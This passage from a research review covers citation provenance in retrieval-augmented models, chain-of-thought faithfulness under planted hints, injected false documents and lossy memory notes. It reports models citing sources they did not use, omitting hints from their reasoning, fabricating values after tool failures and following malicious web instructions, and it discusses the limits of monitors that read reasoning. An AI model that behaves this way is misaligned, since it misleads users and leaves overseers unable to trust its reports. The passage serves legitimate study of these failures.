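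The corrected rates still depend on how far the new value is from the true one. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, 4.6 percent of Qwen2.5 7B's claims and 8.5 percent of the 14B model's came from memory. Moving dates by 120 to 200 years raised those figures to 16.3 and 17.6 percent. A model may well have processed the passage and rejected the date as implausible, which is reasonable. The researchers accept that the test partly measures resistance to contradicting evidence, and they consider the smallest change the closest approximation to provenance. Adding four example answers to a prompt that had none also raised Qwen2.5 7B's rate, from 5.4 to 12.6 percent.

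In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5 14B reported the altered value but added that the source looked wrong, a response the test design did not account for. For instance, it gave 2029 as the year of the last season of *Jersey Shore* but noted that the dates seemed unusually high. The published rate of 13.3 percent counts these answers as passage-based, and leaving them out would raise it to 20.0 percent.

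There is also reason to think the test undercounts. Qwen2.5 7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of its claims, yet it followed the altered text for 191 of those. When the passages are accurate, memory and text agree on those 191 values, so either could be producing the answer. The substitution shows which source the model follows when the two conflict, but in ordinary use they usually don't conflict, and the method can't show which one the model relied on then.

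### Checking that a passage supports a claim

Automatic citation checks usually test for entailment, meaning whether the claim follows from the passage. A small language model reads both and returns a score. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes an informal version from earlier work, in which a person asks whether "According to this source," could truthfully go in front of the statement.

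Abbas and colleagues tried to use entailment to tell whether a claim came from memory or from the passages. They report AUROC (the same measure as the AUC used for hallucination detectors), which is the chance that a claim from memory gets a more suspicious score than one based on the passages. Entailment averaged 0.51 across the six models, and guessing would give 0.5. Three other entailment checkers did little better. Checking only the cited passage gave 0.53 for Qwen2.5 7B, which is also indistinguishable from chance.

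One explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote, so the citation passes an entailment check. For ordinary passages this must be right, because such a post-rationalised citation supports its claim by definition, and even a perfect entailment checker would approve it.

The experiment doesn't demonstrate this, however, because the checkers were given the altered passages. None of Qwen2.5 7B's 35 memory claims had its value in the cited passage, while 96.5 percent of the cited passage-based claims did. Searching the passage for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The entailment checker missed the contradictions and gave the memory claims a higher average score, 0.329 against 0.214. The chance-level result therefore shows a weakness in how these checkers handle numbers. The argument against using entailment to test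 provenance is logical and doesn't depend on this result.

Entailment checking is still useful because many citations aren't correct. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write reports with links. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of links worked, but the sources supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims attached to them. When GPT-5.4 could make up to 150 tool calls instead of 2, its share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent.

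A language model did the scoring after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements. The software also applied each citation to any uncited sentences before it, so it may have checked some claims against sources that weren't meant to support them. Even so, citations that don't support their claims are a more immediate problem for readers of these reports than post-rationalisation.

### What separates memory from reading

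Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods on the same claims, including several of the context-attribution methods that measure a passage's influence by deleting text.

| What the method measures | Methods tested | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| How the passages change the model's prediction at the disputed value | Change in entropy, Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.79 |
| How the passages change the probability of the whole sentence | ConSens, sentence likelihood | 0.67 to 0.70 |
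| How removing or isolating passages changes that probability | Two forms of leave-one-out, necessity, sufficiency | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim | Entailment | 0.51 |
| Whether memory or text has the higher likelihood | TrustMargin | 0.46 |

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. A sentence may have a dozen tokens, and only one of them may contain the disputed date, so averaging entropy over the sentence dilutes the signal from that token. This probably explains much of the difference between the first two rows.

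The team rebuilt most of these methods from their formulas but ran ContextCite as published, with 64 altered versions of the context for each claim. It scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5 7B. The team suggests that deletion tests something different from substitution. Deleting a passage removes support for every possible date at once, whereas substitution makes the model choose between the date in the text and the one it remembers. ContextCite can therefore measure well how much a sentence contributed to an answer's probability without showing where the answer came from.

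Even the best scores need careful interpretation. Measurements taken with the passages in the prompt gave almost no information about where an answer came from. Once a passage supplies the date, the model is confident of it whether or not it already knew it. The useful information came from the model's predictions without the passages, which indicate whether it already knew the answer.

The model is more likely to use memory when it already knows the answer, but it still seldom does. Of the 220 claims that Qwen2.5 7B could have made without passages, 13.2 percent came from memory, compared with 2.9 percent of the 205 that it could not. Among only the claims the model already knew, the AUROC of the best signal for detecting memory use fell from 0.78 to 0.65. In effect, the detector mostly identifies facts that the model knew, even though the model took most of those facts from the passages.

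A working system also wouldn't know which value to examine. Scoring every number in the answer and keeping the most suspicious one lowered AUROC on Qwen2.5 7B from 0.76 to 0.67.

### When a warning is worth showing

Suppose an operator wants to mark claims that probably came from memory. Some warnings will be false, and some memory claims will go unmarked. Let a false warning cost 1 unit and a missed memory claim cost c units. If the system marks n claims and a share p of them really did come from memory (the precision), it avoids pn misses and issues (1 − p)n false warnings. The net benefit is

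n[pc − (1 − p)] = n[p(1 + c) − 1]

which is positive only when

p > 1 / (1 + c)

If the two errors are equally bad, c is 1 and precision has to exceed 0.50. Abbas and colleagues' best precision was 0.45, on Qwen2.5 14B. Out of 100 warnings, 45 would be right and 55 wrong, so the operator would be 10 units worse off than with no warnings. Memory claims are so rare that false warnings outnumber true ones even when the detector ranks claims reasonably well.

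Missing a claim that came from memory may be worse than a false warning, which only leads someone to check a sound citation. If a miss counts three times as much as a false warning (c = 3), the detector helps when its precision exceeds 0.25. At that weighting, it cut the weighted error total by 32 percent on Qwen2.5 14B, but by 7 percent or less on the other five models. The largest reduction, 46 percent, came at c = 5 and required marking 35 percent of the 14B model's claims. A law firm whose staff check most citations anyway might accept that many warnings, but shoppers would probably learn to ignore them.

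Abbas and colleagues conclude that the detector is not accurate enough to act on. That seems right in general, but a single value for c doesn't account for how people respond to frequent warnings, which could make the detector more or less worth acting on.

### How a model decides to cite

These experiments look at a model's outputs. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, used activation patching to find what inside Llama 3.1 8B makes it add a citation. This method copies an internal state from one run into another, and the study of ATLAS used it in much the same way for copied facts.

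They took short factual questions from a dataset called PopQA and ran each one twice. In one run the prompt contained a supporting document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." In the other it contained an unrelated sentence of the same form. The instructions told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant. After the answer, "Kampala", the model would either open a square bracket to start a citation or write a full stop. The researchers measured the difference D between the model's raw scores for those two tokens, then patched in one state at a time and computed

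score = (D after patching − D with the unrelated document) / (D with the supporting document − D with the unrelated document)

A score of 1 means that patching a state from the supported run into the unrelated run fully restored the tendency to cite, and a score of 0 means that it had no effect.

Swapping the model's state at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question's text was the same in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the early layers detect when a name in the question also appears in the document and mark it as a match. Many attention heads and feed-forward layers in the middle of the network then contribute to the citing behaviour. Corrupting a single head in layer 15 removed more than 60 percent of that behaviour, but no head could restore much of it alone. Van Dort and Heuss take this to mean that the model cites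 only when several conditions hold together.

If the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it, the model's internal state at the answer word should strongly affect the citation. That state wasn't among those with the most effect, and van Dort and Heuss argue that citing may run in parallel with answering and depend heavily on matching names. This would fit the case in which the model cited a cartoon summary for Heath Ledger.

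However, the evidence for two separate processes is indirect. Some late-layer effects clustered at the answer, and the researchers did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. The unrelated documents were randomly chosen sentences, so a matching name and a relevant document nearly always occurred together. A document that mentioned Uganda but not its capital would have tested more directly whether the name alone is enough.

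Van Dort and Heuss could also control the behaviour. Multiplying the outputs of the components that favour citing by 1.2 recovered over 90 percent of missing citations, with little effect on the answers. Multiplying the outputs of a set of necessary components by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. These repairs made citations more accurate but did not make the model use the document. An engineer could increase citations in the same way to make a system look better sourced than it is.

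The components carried over only weakly to HotpotQA, where each question needs several documents. Before any adjustment, Llama cited exactly the required documents for 0.1 percent of 6,808 questions, and amplifying the components raised this to 2.4 percent. The baseline is low partly because the measure allowed no missing or extra documents and didn't count citations phrased like "from Document 1".

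*Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) used a more forgiving measure and gave the model three worked examples. On another multi-document benchmark, MuSiQue, the same Llama model cited 54 percent of the necessary documents when its answer was right, and GPT-5.2 cited 87 percent. When only one document was needed, both models found the right one at least 99 percent of the time, so the difficulty lies largely in citing every step of an argument.

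*FACTUM* complicates the idea that relying on learned knowledge makes a model's citations worse. It examined long reports by two Llama models and found that feed-forward layers, which usually store learned facts, were more active when a citation was correct. A model may cite more accurately when its own knowledge confirms the passage, but the same activity could also mean that the model drew the claim from that knowledge and then found a passage to match. The method can't distinguish these explanations because it looks for citations that don't support the claim, not for ones the model didn't use to produce it. It doesn't detect unsupported citations reliably either, since only a third of those it flagged on the 8B model were unsupported.

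### Is a correct citation enough?

A reader who checks a single claim against a good source does not need to know what happened inside the model. A customer who wants to know the return period, for example, can open passage D and see "30 days". Worledge and colleagues call this kind of support corroborative attribution, which shows that a statement is correct, and distinguish it from contributive attribution, which identifies what produced the statement. Buchmann and Gurevych deliberately evaluate the corroborative kind, and expect a model to cite the relevant document even if it could have stated the fact without that document.

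Readers check few citations. In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants inspected the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10 percent. When readers don't check, they are trusting that the system used the sources it cited. Wallat and colleagues note that in law or medicine, judging whether a complex document supports a claim may take expertise that the reader lacks.

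Where an answer came from also matters when a source changes. If the shop shortened its return period to 14 days, a model that reads the policy would give the new limit, but one that answers from memory might still give 30 days and cite the new policy for it, as Qwen did with the Seljuk Empire. Before the change, every citation from either model would have been correct. The operator needs to know in advance which kind of model it has, because one of the main reasons for using retrieval is to change answers by changing the text.

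An auditor may also want to know what else affected an answer. *ProvenAI* (2026) gives an example in which a model was asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark lists as evidence, so a check of the citations alone would have found nothing to investigate. But when the researchers removed the ten retrieved documents one at a time, one of the cited documents had little influence, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or the set of citations. This is only one example, and a change in the citations doesn't show that the removed document shaped the answer.

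### Larger models and other kinds of claims

The detailed evidence comes mostly from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and Abbas and colleagues could test only claims containing a number they could change. About 70 percent of ASQA answers had such a number, but only 16.5 percent of answers on ELI5, which asks for longer explanations, did. Results may differ for claims about causes, obligations or exceptions, such as the shop's hygiene rule.

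The evidence is mixed on whether the largest models rely more on memory. Within the Qwen family, the share of claims from memory tended to rise with size, but the commercial models tested in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* nearly always followed a single source that contradicted what they had learned in training.

However, when the models gave their own answer before seeing the source, the rate fell from 99.1 to 85.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 98.4 to 84.0 percent for GPT-5.5. An agent that drafts an answer and then searches for support is in a similar position. The models weren't asked for citations, so the study can't show whether they would have attached one to the answers they didn't change.

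Researchers could test this on a commercial model, because substitution needs only an edited passage and a second answer. The edits would have to be small and believable, since a stronger model is more likely to flag a strange date.

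## Whether written reasoning reveals the influence of retrieved text

An agent that searches repeatedly leaves a much longer record than a one-line citation. Suppose the shop runs its assistant as an agent, and a customer asks for a quiet kettle under £40. The agent writes a query, reads ten product pages, reasons about them in writing, searches again for reviews, and recommends a kettle. The queries, results and chain of thought are all text, so an engineer can list every passage the model received. But the list doesn't show which passage determined the answer. If the model rejected the best kettle because of one angry review, it might mention the review in its chain of thought, or it might write only about price and noise.

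### Tests with planted hints

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer. The hint might be the user's opinion, a visual pattern that marked one option, or an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space can't fully explain the omissions.

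Both models are now old. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions both without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. These figures are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

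Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling these omissions unfaithful, because a few paragraphs can't list everything that affected a computation spread across a whole network, and an explanation may be incomplete without being false. They tested three small models and, like earlier researchers, found that the chains of thought for at least 80 percent of the switched answers didn't mention the hint. But when they replaced those chains of thought with three dots, more than 20 percent of the answers changed in many of their set-ups, so the text had contributed to those answers even though it left out the hint.

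The researchers also generated 128 chains of thought for each question and used them to estimate the chance that at least one in a smaller batch would mention the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B had a close to 90 percent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. For hints in metadata or visual marks, extra attempts barely raised the chance.

The 90 percent figure could arise even if a single chain of thought rarely mentioned the hint. If each had a 13 percent chance of mentioning it, 16 independent attempts would include at least one mention 89 percent of the time. An auditor who can rerun a question might benefit from the extra attempts, but a monitor has only the one chain of thought that led to the action.

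Their most relevant finding for search agents is that a hint can influence the answer by shaping the written reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions it. After reading the angry review, for example, the shop's agent might write "reliability matters most here" and choose accordingly. That sentence would be part of the reasoning that led to the choice, but the engineer couldn't tell from reading it that the review had prompted it.

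It is unclear how well these rates apply to retrieval, because most of the hints are things a model shouldn't rely on, whereas retrieved passages are meant to be used. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. If search agents behaved the same way, they would comment on suspicious passages but use helpful ones without mentioning them.

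### When the hint arrives through a search

Few researchers have put a hint in a retrieved document and then checked whether the model's reasoning disclosed it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) partly tests this by using ordinary details in a file. Adding one sentence about an applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's loan decision, and the model didn't cite religion as a reason.

*Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether written reasoning reveals the influence of retrieved text. Davidson, Šakota and colleagues asked commercial models to rank seven items, gave them a fabricated search result that favoured one item, and had them explain their rankings. About 30 percent of the explanations that mentioned the fabricated material described an effect that didn't match the item's actual change in rank. In 83 cases the explanation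 treated the material as neutral, but the item's rank still changed in about half of them. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 called the search result fabricated and still ranked the item higher.

Some of the disagreement may be noise, because an item can move between two runs by chance. The models also wrote these explanations for the reader, and their developers don't release the private chains of thought. The experiment is therefore a better test of what a customer would see than of what a developer could monitor.

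Written reasoning revealed the influence of added text much better when the text gave the model a reason it could openly cite. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) posed 24 workplace decisions, each with a more cautious and a less cautious option, and added an account of good or bad experiences elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious option 50 percent of the time without an account and less than 1 percent of the time after a bad one. All 48 chains of thought the researchers read from Qwen3 32B used the account to support the recommendation, though in 25 the model first acknowledged some limit to the evidence. In one, it noted that the account showed a correlation, not a rule, and then relied on it to justify publishing after a single proofread.

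The researchers chose these 48 cases for inspection, so they may not be typical. In the main experiments, they put the accounts in a user's message. When they delivered the same text as a tool's response instead, four of five open models still shifted in the expected directions, though mostly by less.

Even when a model names a passage, the reader may not be able to tell whether the passage made an answer more or less likely. In a shopping task with one correct answer, Zheng and colleagues added reviews of features the customer hadn't asked about. A review that praised an inferior product raised the probability of choosing it by 19 percentage points, and a review that criticised the product raised it by 17. If a model mentions a complaint about a product, the complaint might therefore have made the model more likely to choose that product.

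Properly checking whether a chain of thought reveals what influenced the output requires a separate measure of that influence. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes a method for search agents that deletes one of ten results at a single step, then replays the later steps with the earlier ones unchanged. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) looks for words whose removal changes the output even though the model judges that it wouldn't. Researchers could supply the missing test for retrieved text by deleting search results in this way and comparing the effects with the agent's written reasoning.

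### A one-sided selection of ordinary documents

Sometimes the influence comes from many passages together. In *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, Usman (2026) gave seven open models six questions about remote work, such as whether a company should expand its offices. Each model first read 45 short posts, of which 35 favoured one side and 10 were neutral. A paired run used posts that favoured the other side, and there were 20 such pairs. The model either scrolled through the posts as a social feed and reacted to them, or received the same 45 texts as a dossier of retrieved documents.

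Usman scored the answers 0 for the office, 1 for a mixture and 2 for remote work. The table shows how far the average answer moved toward the favoured side between paired runs, out of a maximum of 2.

| Model | Feed | Retrieved dossier | Dossier with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Apertus | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
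| Granite 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Nemotron 3 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| OLMo 3 | 0.83 | 1.02 | 0.84 |

Models that shifted a lot with the feed also tended to shift a lot with the dossier. When models were warned that an untrusted ranking system had chosen the documents and might have overrepresented one viewpoint, the shift fell by an average of only 0.025, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.281). OLMo 3 accounted for all of that average reduction, since the changes in the other six models cancelled out.

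The models' final answers were single letters, and most of the models had their thinking mode turned off. The study therefore measures whether retrieved text influenced the answers, but not whether the models disclosed that influence. It is hard to see what disclosure would look like here, because an agent could truthfully name the five posts it found most persuasive, and an auditor could check all five without learning that the search had left out posts arguing the other side.

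Retrieval is also meant to shift answers toward the evidence, and Usman doesn't call any of the answers wrong. The posts were synthetic and covered one subject. In a separate test of three GPT-5.6 agents, none of the shifts from the 45 posts was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although Usman cautions that this doesn't prove the agents are robust.

### One false document

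*DRNoise* (2026) tests research agents on questions that do have a right answer. Each of its 100 tasks requires the agent to combine several records. One task is to find which supplier held a current safety certificate and delivered all three March shipments on time. Two separate chains of records lead to Brindle Components, but no record names it as the answer. *DRNoise* then adds one ordinary-looking trade review that names Orison Fabrication as the answer, and changes nothing else.

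| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Previously correct answers that switched to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

An agent can fail because it never finds the records that refute the false document, or because it finds them and gives the false answer anyway. *DRNoise* expresses the total risk as

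d = (1 − r) δ₀ + r δ₁

where d is the probability of giving the false answer and r is the probability of finding a refutation before the search stops. δ₀ and δ₁ are the probabilities of giving the false answer without and with a refutation. Suppose r is 0.4, δ₀ is 0.95 and δ₁ is 0.5. The risk is then 0.77. Searching until a refutation always turned up would lower it only to 0.5, because the agent would still ignore half of what it found.

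The researchers didn't estimate these probabilities, but their tests of GPT-5.4 suggest that stopping the search early explains much of the failure. Adding the false document to the collection reduced the average number of searches from 7.1 to 4.5, and the number of tasks in which the agent found a complete chain of records from 45 to 16. When the researchers put all the records in the prompt, the agent answered 91 of 100 questions correctly despite the false document.

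GPT-5.4 also sometimes failed to use evidence it had retrieved. It had retrieved a complete chain in 10 of the 68 tasks on which it switched from the right answer to the false one. In one of these searches, a record showed that a shipment from the supplier Rook Machining was due at 11:30 and arrived at 12:06, which ruled that supplier out. The agent saw the record twice and still answered Rook Machining. The team picked this search and two others for close study, so the three searches don't show how common each kind of failure is.

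That study examined the text the agent retrieved but not its reasoning, so it can't show whether the agent noticed the late delivery. Sometimes the reasoning exposes such a mistake. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) gives an example from Search-R1, an agent trained to search. Search-R1 retrieved a passage naming a man's parents as Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman, then wrote that it had no information about Louisa Goldman's husband. A reader could find the error by comparing the passage with the reasoning.

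A general instruction to verify answers raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on *DRNoise* from 12 to 28 percent. An instruction to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 67 percent, but whoever wrote it knew what the attack looked like. Usman's warning may have had so little effect because its readers had nothing to check. None of the 45 posts was false, and the missing posts weren't in the prompt.

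### Values that no tool returned

Agents also report evidence they never received. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash by having it look up exact values, such as an account balance, with tools that always returned unusable output. A response counted as dishonest if it presented a value without a warning or invented a reason for withholding one, such as a policy against sharing balances. Depending on the prompt, 10 to 25 percent of responses were dishonest. Invented reasons were rare, at 1.7 percent or less. The other dishonest responses included made-up numbers but also cruder errors, such as giving the customer a string of corrupted characters as the balance.

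The most important factor was whether the tool reported its failure. When the prompt told the model to base its answer on the tool's value, no responses were dishonest if the tool returned an error status, but 45.3 percent were dishonest if it returned "ok" with the value redacted. A search that finds nothing relevant is usually closer to the "ok" case, because the software ran correctly and returned its results.

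Sethi and colleagues then compared ways of changing that prompt.

| Instruction | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Base the answer on the tool's value | 14.10% |
| The same, plus an instruction to verify the value | 6.54% |
| An instruction to verify the value, in place of the original | 4.51% |
| The original, plus a required status line | 0.87% |

Before answering, the model had to write a status line that read either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". Of the 688 test items, 92 improved and one got worse.

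Sethi and colleagues argue that this worked because it gave the model something to do other than answer. The verification instructions told it to check the value but not what to write if the check failed. This fits the earlier result, since a model that writes "FAILED" in effect supplies the error report that the tool left out. Putting the line first probably also helps, because "FAILED" is then already in the text when the model writes its answer.

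The added instruction also lists most of the kinds of failure in the test, which may explain part of its advantage. Every tool result was unusable, so the test can't show whether the instruction also leads a model to reject good results. Still, adding it to the standard prompts of three widely used agent frameworks cut dishonest responses by about half to four-fifths.

An engineer can catch this kind of error from the log, without reading the chain of thought, by checking whether a balance given in the answer appears in the tool's response.

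### Unreported or concealed

An influence is unreported if what the model writes leaves it out, and concealed if the model recognised it and withheld it. Concealment is much harder to establish. Researchers have looked for it by comparing a model's private thinking with its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) took cases where a hint had changed the answer and searched both the thinking and the answer for words related to the hint.

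| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking mentions the hint | 32.3% | 55.5% |
| Thinking doesn't mention it | 0.5% | 11.7% |

Young found a similar gap and suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. That seems too strong, because a final answer is usually a summary and nobody had asked these models to list their influences. Keyword searches also count mentions in which the model dismisses the hint. The table does show that an operator who can read the thinking learns much more than a customer who sees only the answer.

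*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that ordinary chains of thought omitted about 80 percent of influences from the prompt. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised disclosure by 1.1 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This notice would probably have had some effect if the models had been hiding influences from observers. Disclosure rose by 6 percentage points when models were warned that responses hiding influences would be flagged. When asked directly to acknowledge influences, models reported more influences that hadn't occurred.

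Training can also make disclosure rarer, even without any intent to hide anything. When Chen, Benton and colleagues trained models in settings where following a hint earned rewards, the models came to rely on the hints but mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time. Developers often train search agents by rewarding correct answers, which could cause a similar decline.

Sometimes the reasoning and the answer omit the same thing. Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, studied service agents that can write private notes before replying. In one case, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose from a larger order, but the policy allowed customers to cancel only whole orders. An agent without private notes explained this, and the customer kept the order. An agent that had to write notes asked only for the reason, and the customer went ahead. Its note, which the paper reproduces,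 didn't mention the rule either. A monitor would have needed to compare the conversation with the policy to notice the omission.

### Tasks that require written steps

Hint experiments may underestimate how much written reasoning reveals on harder tasks. Korbak and colleagues point out that these experiments mostly use simple questions and don't separate what a model has to write down from what it writes by habit. When a task requires written steps, some of the evidence has to appear in the text.

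The supplier question in *DRNoise* may be such a task. To reach Brindle Components, an agent has to match a vendor code to a name, the name to a certificate, and the certificate's holder to three delivery times. A model that did this would probably write down some of these steps, while one that copied the name from the trade review wouldn't need to. A monitor could then treat the missing steps as a warning, even if the chain of thought never mentioned the review. *DRNoise* didn't test this, but it would be easy to try on the paper's tasks.

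Models may also reveal the influence of retrieved text out of habit, even when a task doesn't require written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues note that agents that follow malicious instructions on a web page often say so, for example by writing that they are transferring money because the website told them to. But Korbak and colleagues also warn that a chain of thought can contain the steps a task requires and still leave out other important reasoning. They expect fewer tasks to require written steps as models learn to do more without them. A model that could match the codes, certificates and delivery times without writing out the steps would leave the same short chain of thought as one that had copied the review.

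## What is lost when sources and memories are rewritten

An engineer who wants to check an agent's answer can compare it with the text the agent read, but that text may not be the original. Some systems shorten retrieved documents before the model sees them, and many memory systems store a model's notes on a conversation instead of the conversation itself. Anyone with access can read the notes, but they may omit what a reader needs to judge a claim, such as who made it and how sure that person was.

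### How a guess becomes a fact

Suppose that on 4 March a customer tells the shop's assistant, "My flatmate thinks the kettle might be tripping the fuse." A typical memory system selects remarks that seem worth keeping and has a language model summarise them. It then merges the summary with older notes on the same subject, such as a note that the customer bought the kettle in January.

| Step | Text | What has gone |
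|---|---|---|
| Conversation | "My flatmate thinks the kettle might be tripping the fuse." (4 March) | Nothing |
| Summary | On 4 March, the customer said that the kettle might be tripping the fuse. | The flatmate |
| Merged note | The customer's kettle, bought in January, trips the fuse. | The doubt and the date of the remark |

An encoder embeds the merged note, and the system adds it to the index. When the customer asks for a refund in June, the search finds the note and the assistant treats the fault as established, although the flatmate was guessing and the toaster was the cause.

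Context attribution would correctly show that the note influenced the answer, and a citation to the note would be correct and faithful. But the system made the mistake when it turned the conversation into the note, so an engineer can find it only if the system also kept the conversation. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) adds that these systems usually extract a memory only once, before anyone knows what later questions will require, so an early mistake stays in the store.

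In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) gives the example of an agent that receives the message "someone said Alice was promoted this morning". Its memory system records that Alice became an administrator on a particular date, and a later step uses that record to give her access she was never meant to have. Kwon's software compares each stored note with its source and checks for missing hedges, speakers and dates. It flagged five of eight notes that the memory product mem0 had written from hedged hearsay. The software relies on a word list, which can't catch every such loss because English has too many ways to express doubt. On expert-annotated text, the list found 94 percent of negations but only 66 percent of hedges and 49 percent of attributions.

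*Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) checked whether 400 ordinary notes, written by two memory systems about test conversations, were supported by the passages they cited. The cited passages were insufficient for 42.5 percent of the notes in one dataset and 51 percent in the other. A search of the earlier conversation found the missing support for about 60 percent of these, which left 17 to 21 percent of all the notes unsupported. The search was limited and may have missed support for some of them. Language models made most of the judgements, but human reviewers agreed with 96 percent of a sample.

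One of the unsupported notes concerned a woman who hoped to set up a sports academy. A separate remark mentioned that she had supportive friends and contacts. The note recorded that she was already building the academy with their support. Each part had some basis in the conversation, but nothing in it supported combining them.

Such changes became much more common as models kept rewriting the notes. With Gemma 4 31B, the share of notes that changed the time of an event rose from 8.4 percent at the first writing to 69.7 percent by the fourth round. The share that changed an event's status as planned, uncertain or real rose from 15.8 to 78.1 percent. Liu and Zhao caution that the settings and the mix of notes also changed between rounds, so repeated rewriting may not explain the whole increase.

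Even when a model checked each note before saving it, most unsupported notes were accepted. The three models tested accepted 59 to 90 percent of them, depending on the model and the method. More detailed checking could also cause a model to reject valid notes. When Gemma had to confirm four extra details, all of them true, it accepted only 2.6 percent of valid notes, down from 93.3 percent.

### What agents do with a confident note

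In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), Kwon tested how rewritten memories affect decisions. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, turned a tentative remark about Alice's promotion into a flat statement in all ten constructed cases. A store that kept each message verbatim preserved the tentative wording every time.

Kwon then gave five models different wordings of the false claim that Alice was an administrator and asked them to decide access requests. Adding a source ("a user states") substantially changed the decisions of only one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding "probably" stopped both Claude models from granting any unauthorised access and cut such approvals by at least half in the other three. Expressions of doubt therefore affected the models' decisions, but they are among the first things a rewrite removes.

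The same problem can arise without an attacker or a false statement. In another test, Alice had been an administrator but had lost the role in a session the agent never saw. Both products kept the promotion as a current fact, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved 69 percent of the access requests with mem0 and 75 percent with LangMem. When the correction came in the same conversation, both products updated their notes and the model approved none of the unauthorised requests. Each condition had only 16 requests, all constructed, so these figures don't show how often this happens in practice.

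Labelling a note "unverified" reduced unauthorised approvals but did not reliably stop them. Telling the models to distrust their memory made them refer every request to a person, even when the memory was right. Adding a second source helped most. When they also had a reliable staff directory, all three models that Kwon tested made the right decision every time. The shop's assistant could similarly ask for evidence of the fault before approving a refund.

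### Citations that lead to a summary

Retrieved documents can lose their origins too. To save tokens, some RAG systems compress passages before the model reads them, by selecting sentences or writing a new summary. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied how this compression affects citations. Qwen2.5 7B answered questions from the compressed text and cited numbered parts of it. Mody scored each citation first against the text the model had read and then against the original sources.

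Unlike selected sentences, a newly written summary carries no link to its source document, so the software had to search for a source. It took the ten original sentences with the most similar wording and kept any that an entailment model judged to support the summary. If none did, the citation received no credit.

The table shows citation precision, the share of citations that the entailment model accepted, on 944 questions from ASQA. The compressors' target was a quarter of the original length.

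| What the model read | Precision against that text | Precision against the original sources |
|---|---|---|
| Full passages | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Selected sentences | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Summaries from a RECOMP-style compressor | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Passages with individual tokens removed | 0.53 | 0.10 |

On QASPER, which asks questions about research papers, the RECOMP-style compressor scored 0.55 against its own summaries and 0.06 against the papers.

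In one example, the model answered that Virginia has 34 state parks and cited document 1. Document 1 gave that number, but the document was a summary written by the compressor. A reader who followed the citation would find the same claim and be no closer to its source, a problem Mody calls attribution laundering.

The 0.12 suggests that the link to the source was missing and that software often couldn't restore it. It doesn't mean that the other 88 percent of citations were false. The same entailment model selected the sources and scored the citations, so its errors could reinforce each other, and the method can't detect when a summary sentence needs two original sentences to support it. Even full passages scored only 0.51. A second entailment model gave similar results for the RECOMP-style compressor on 100 ASQA questions, 0.78 and 0.13, but no people checked either model's judgements.

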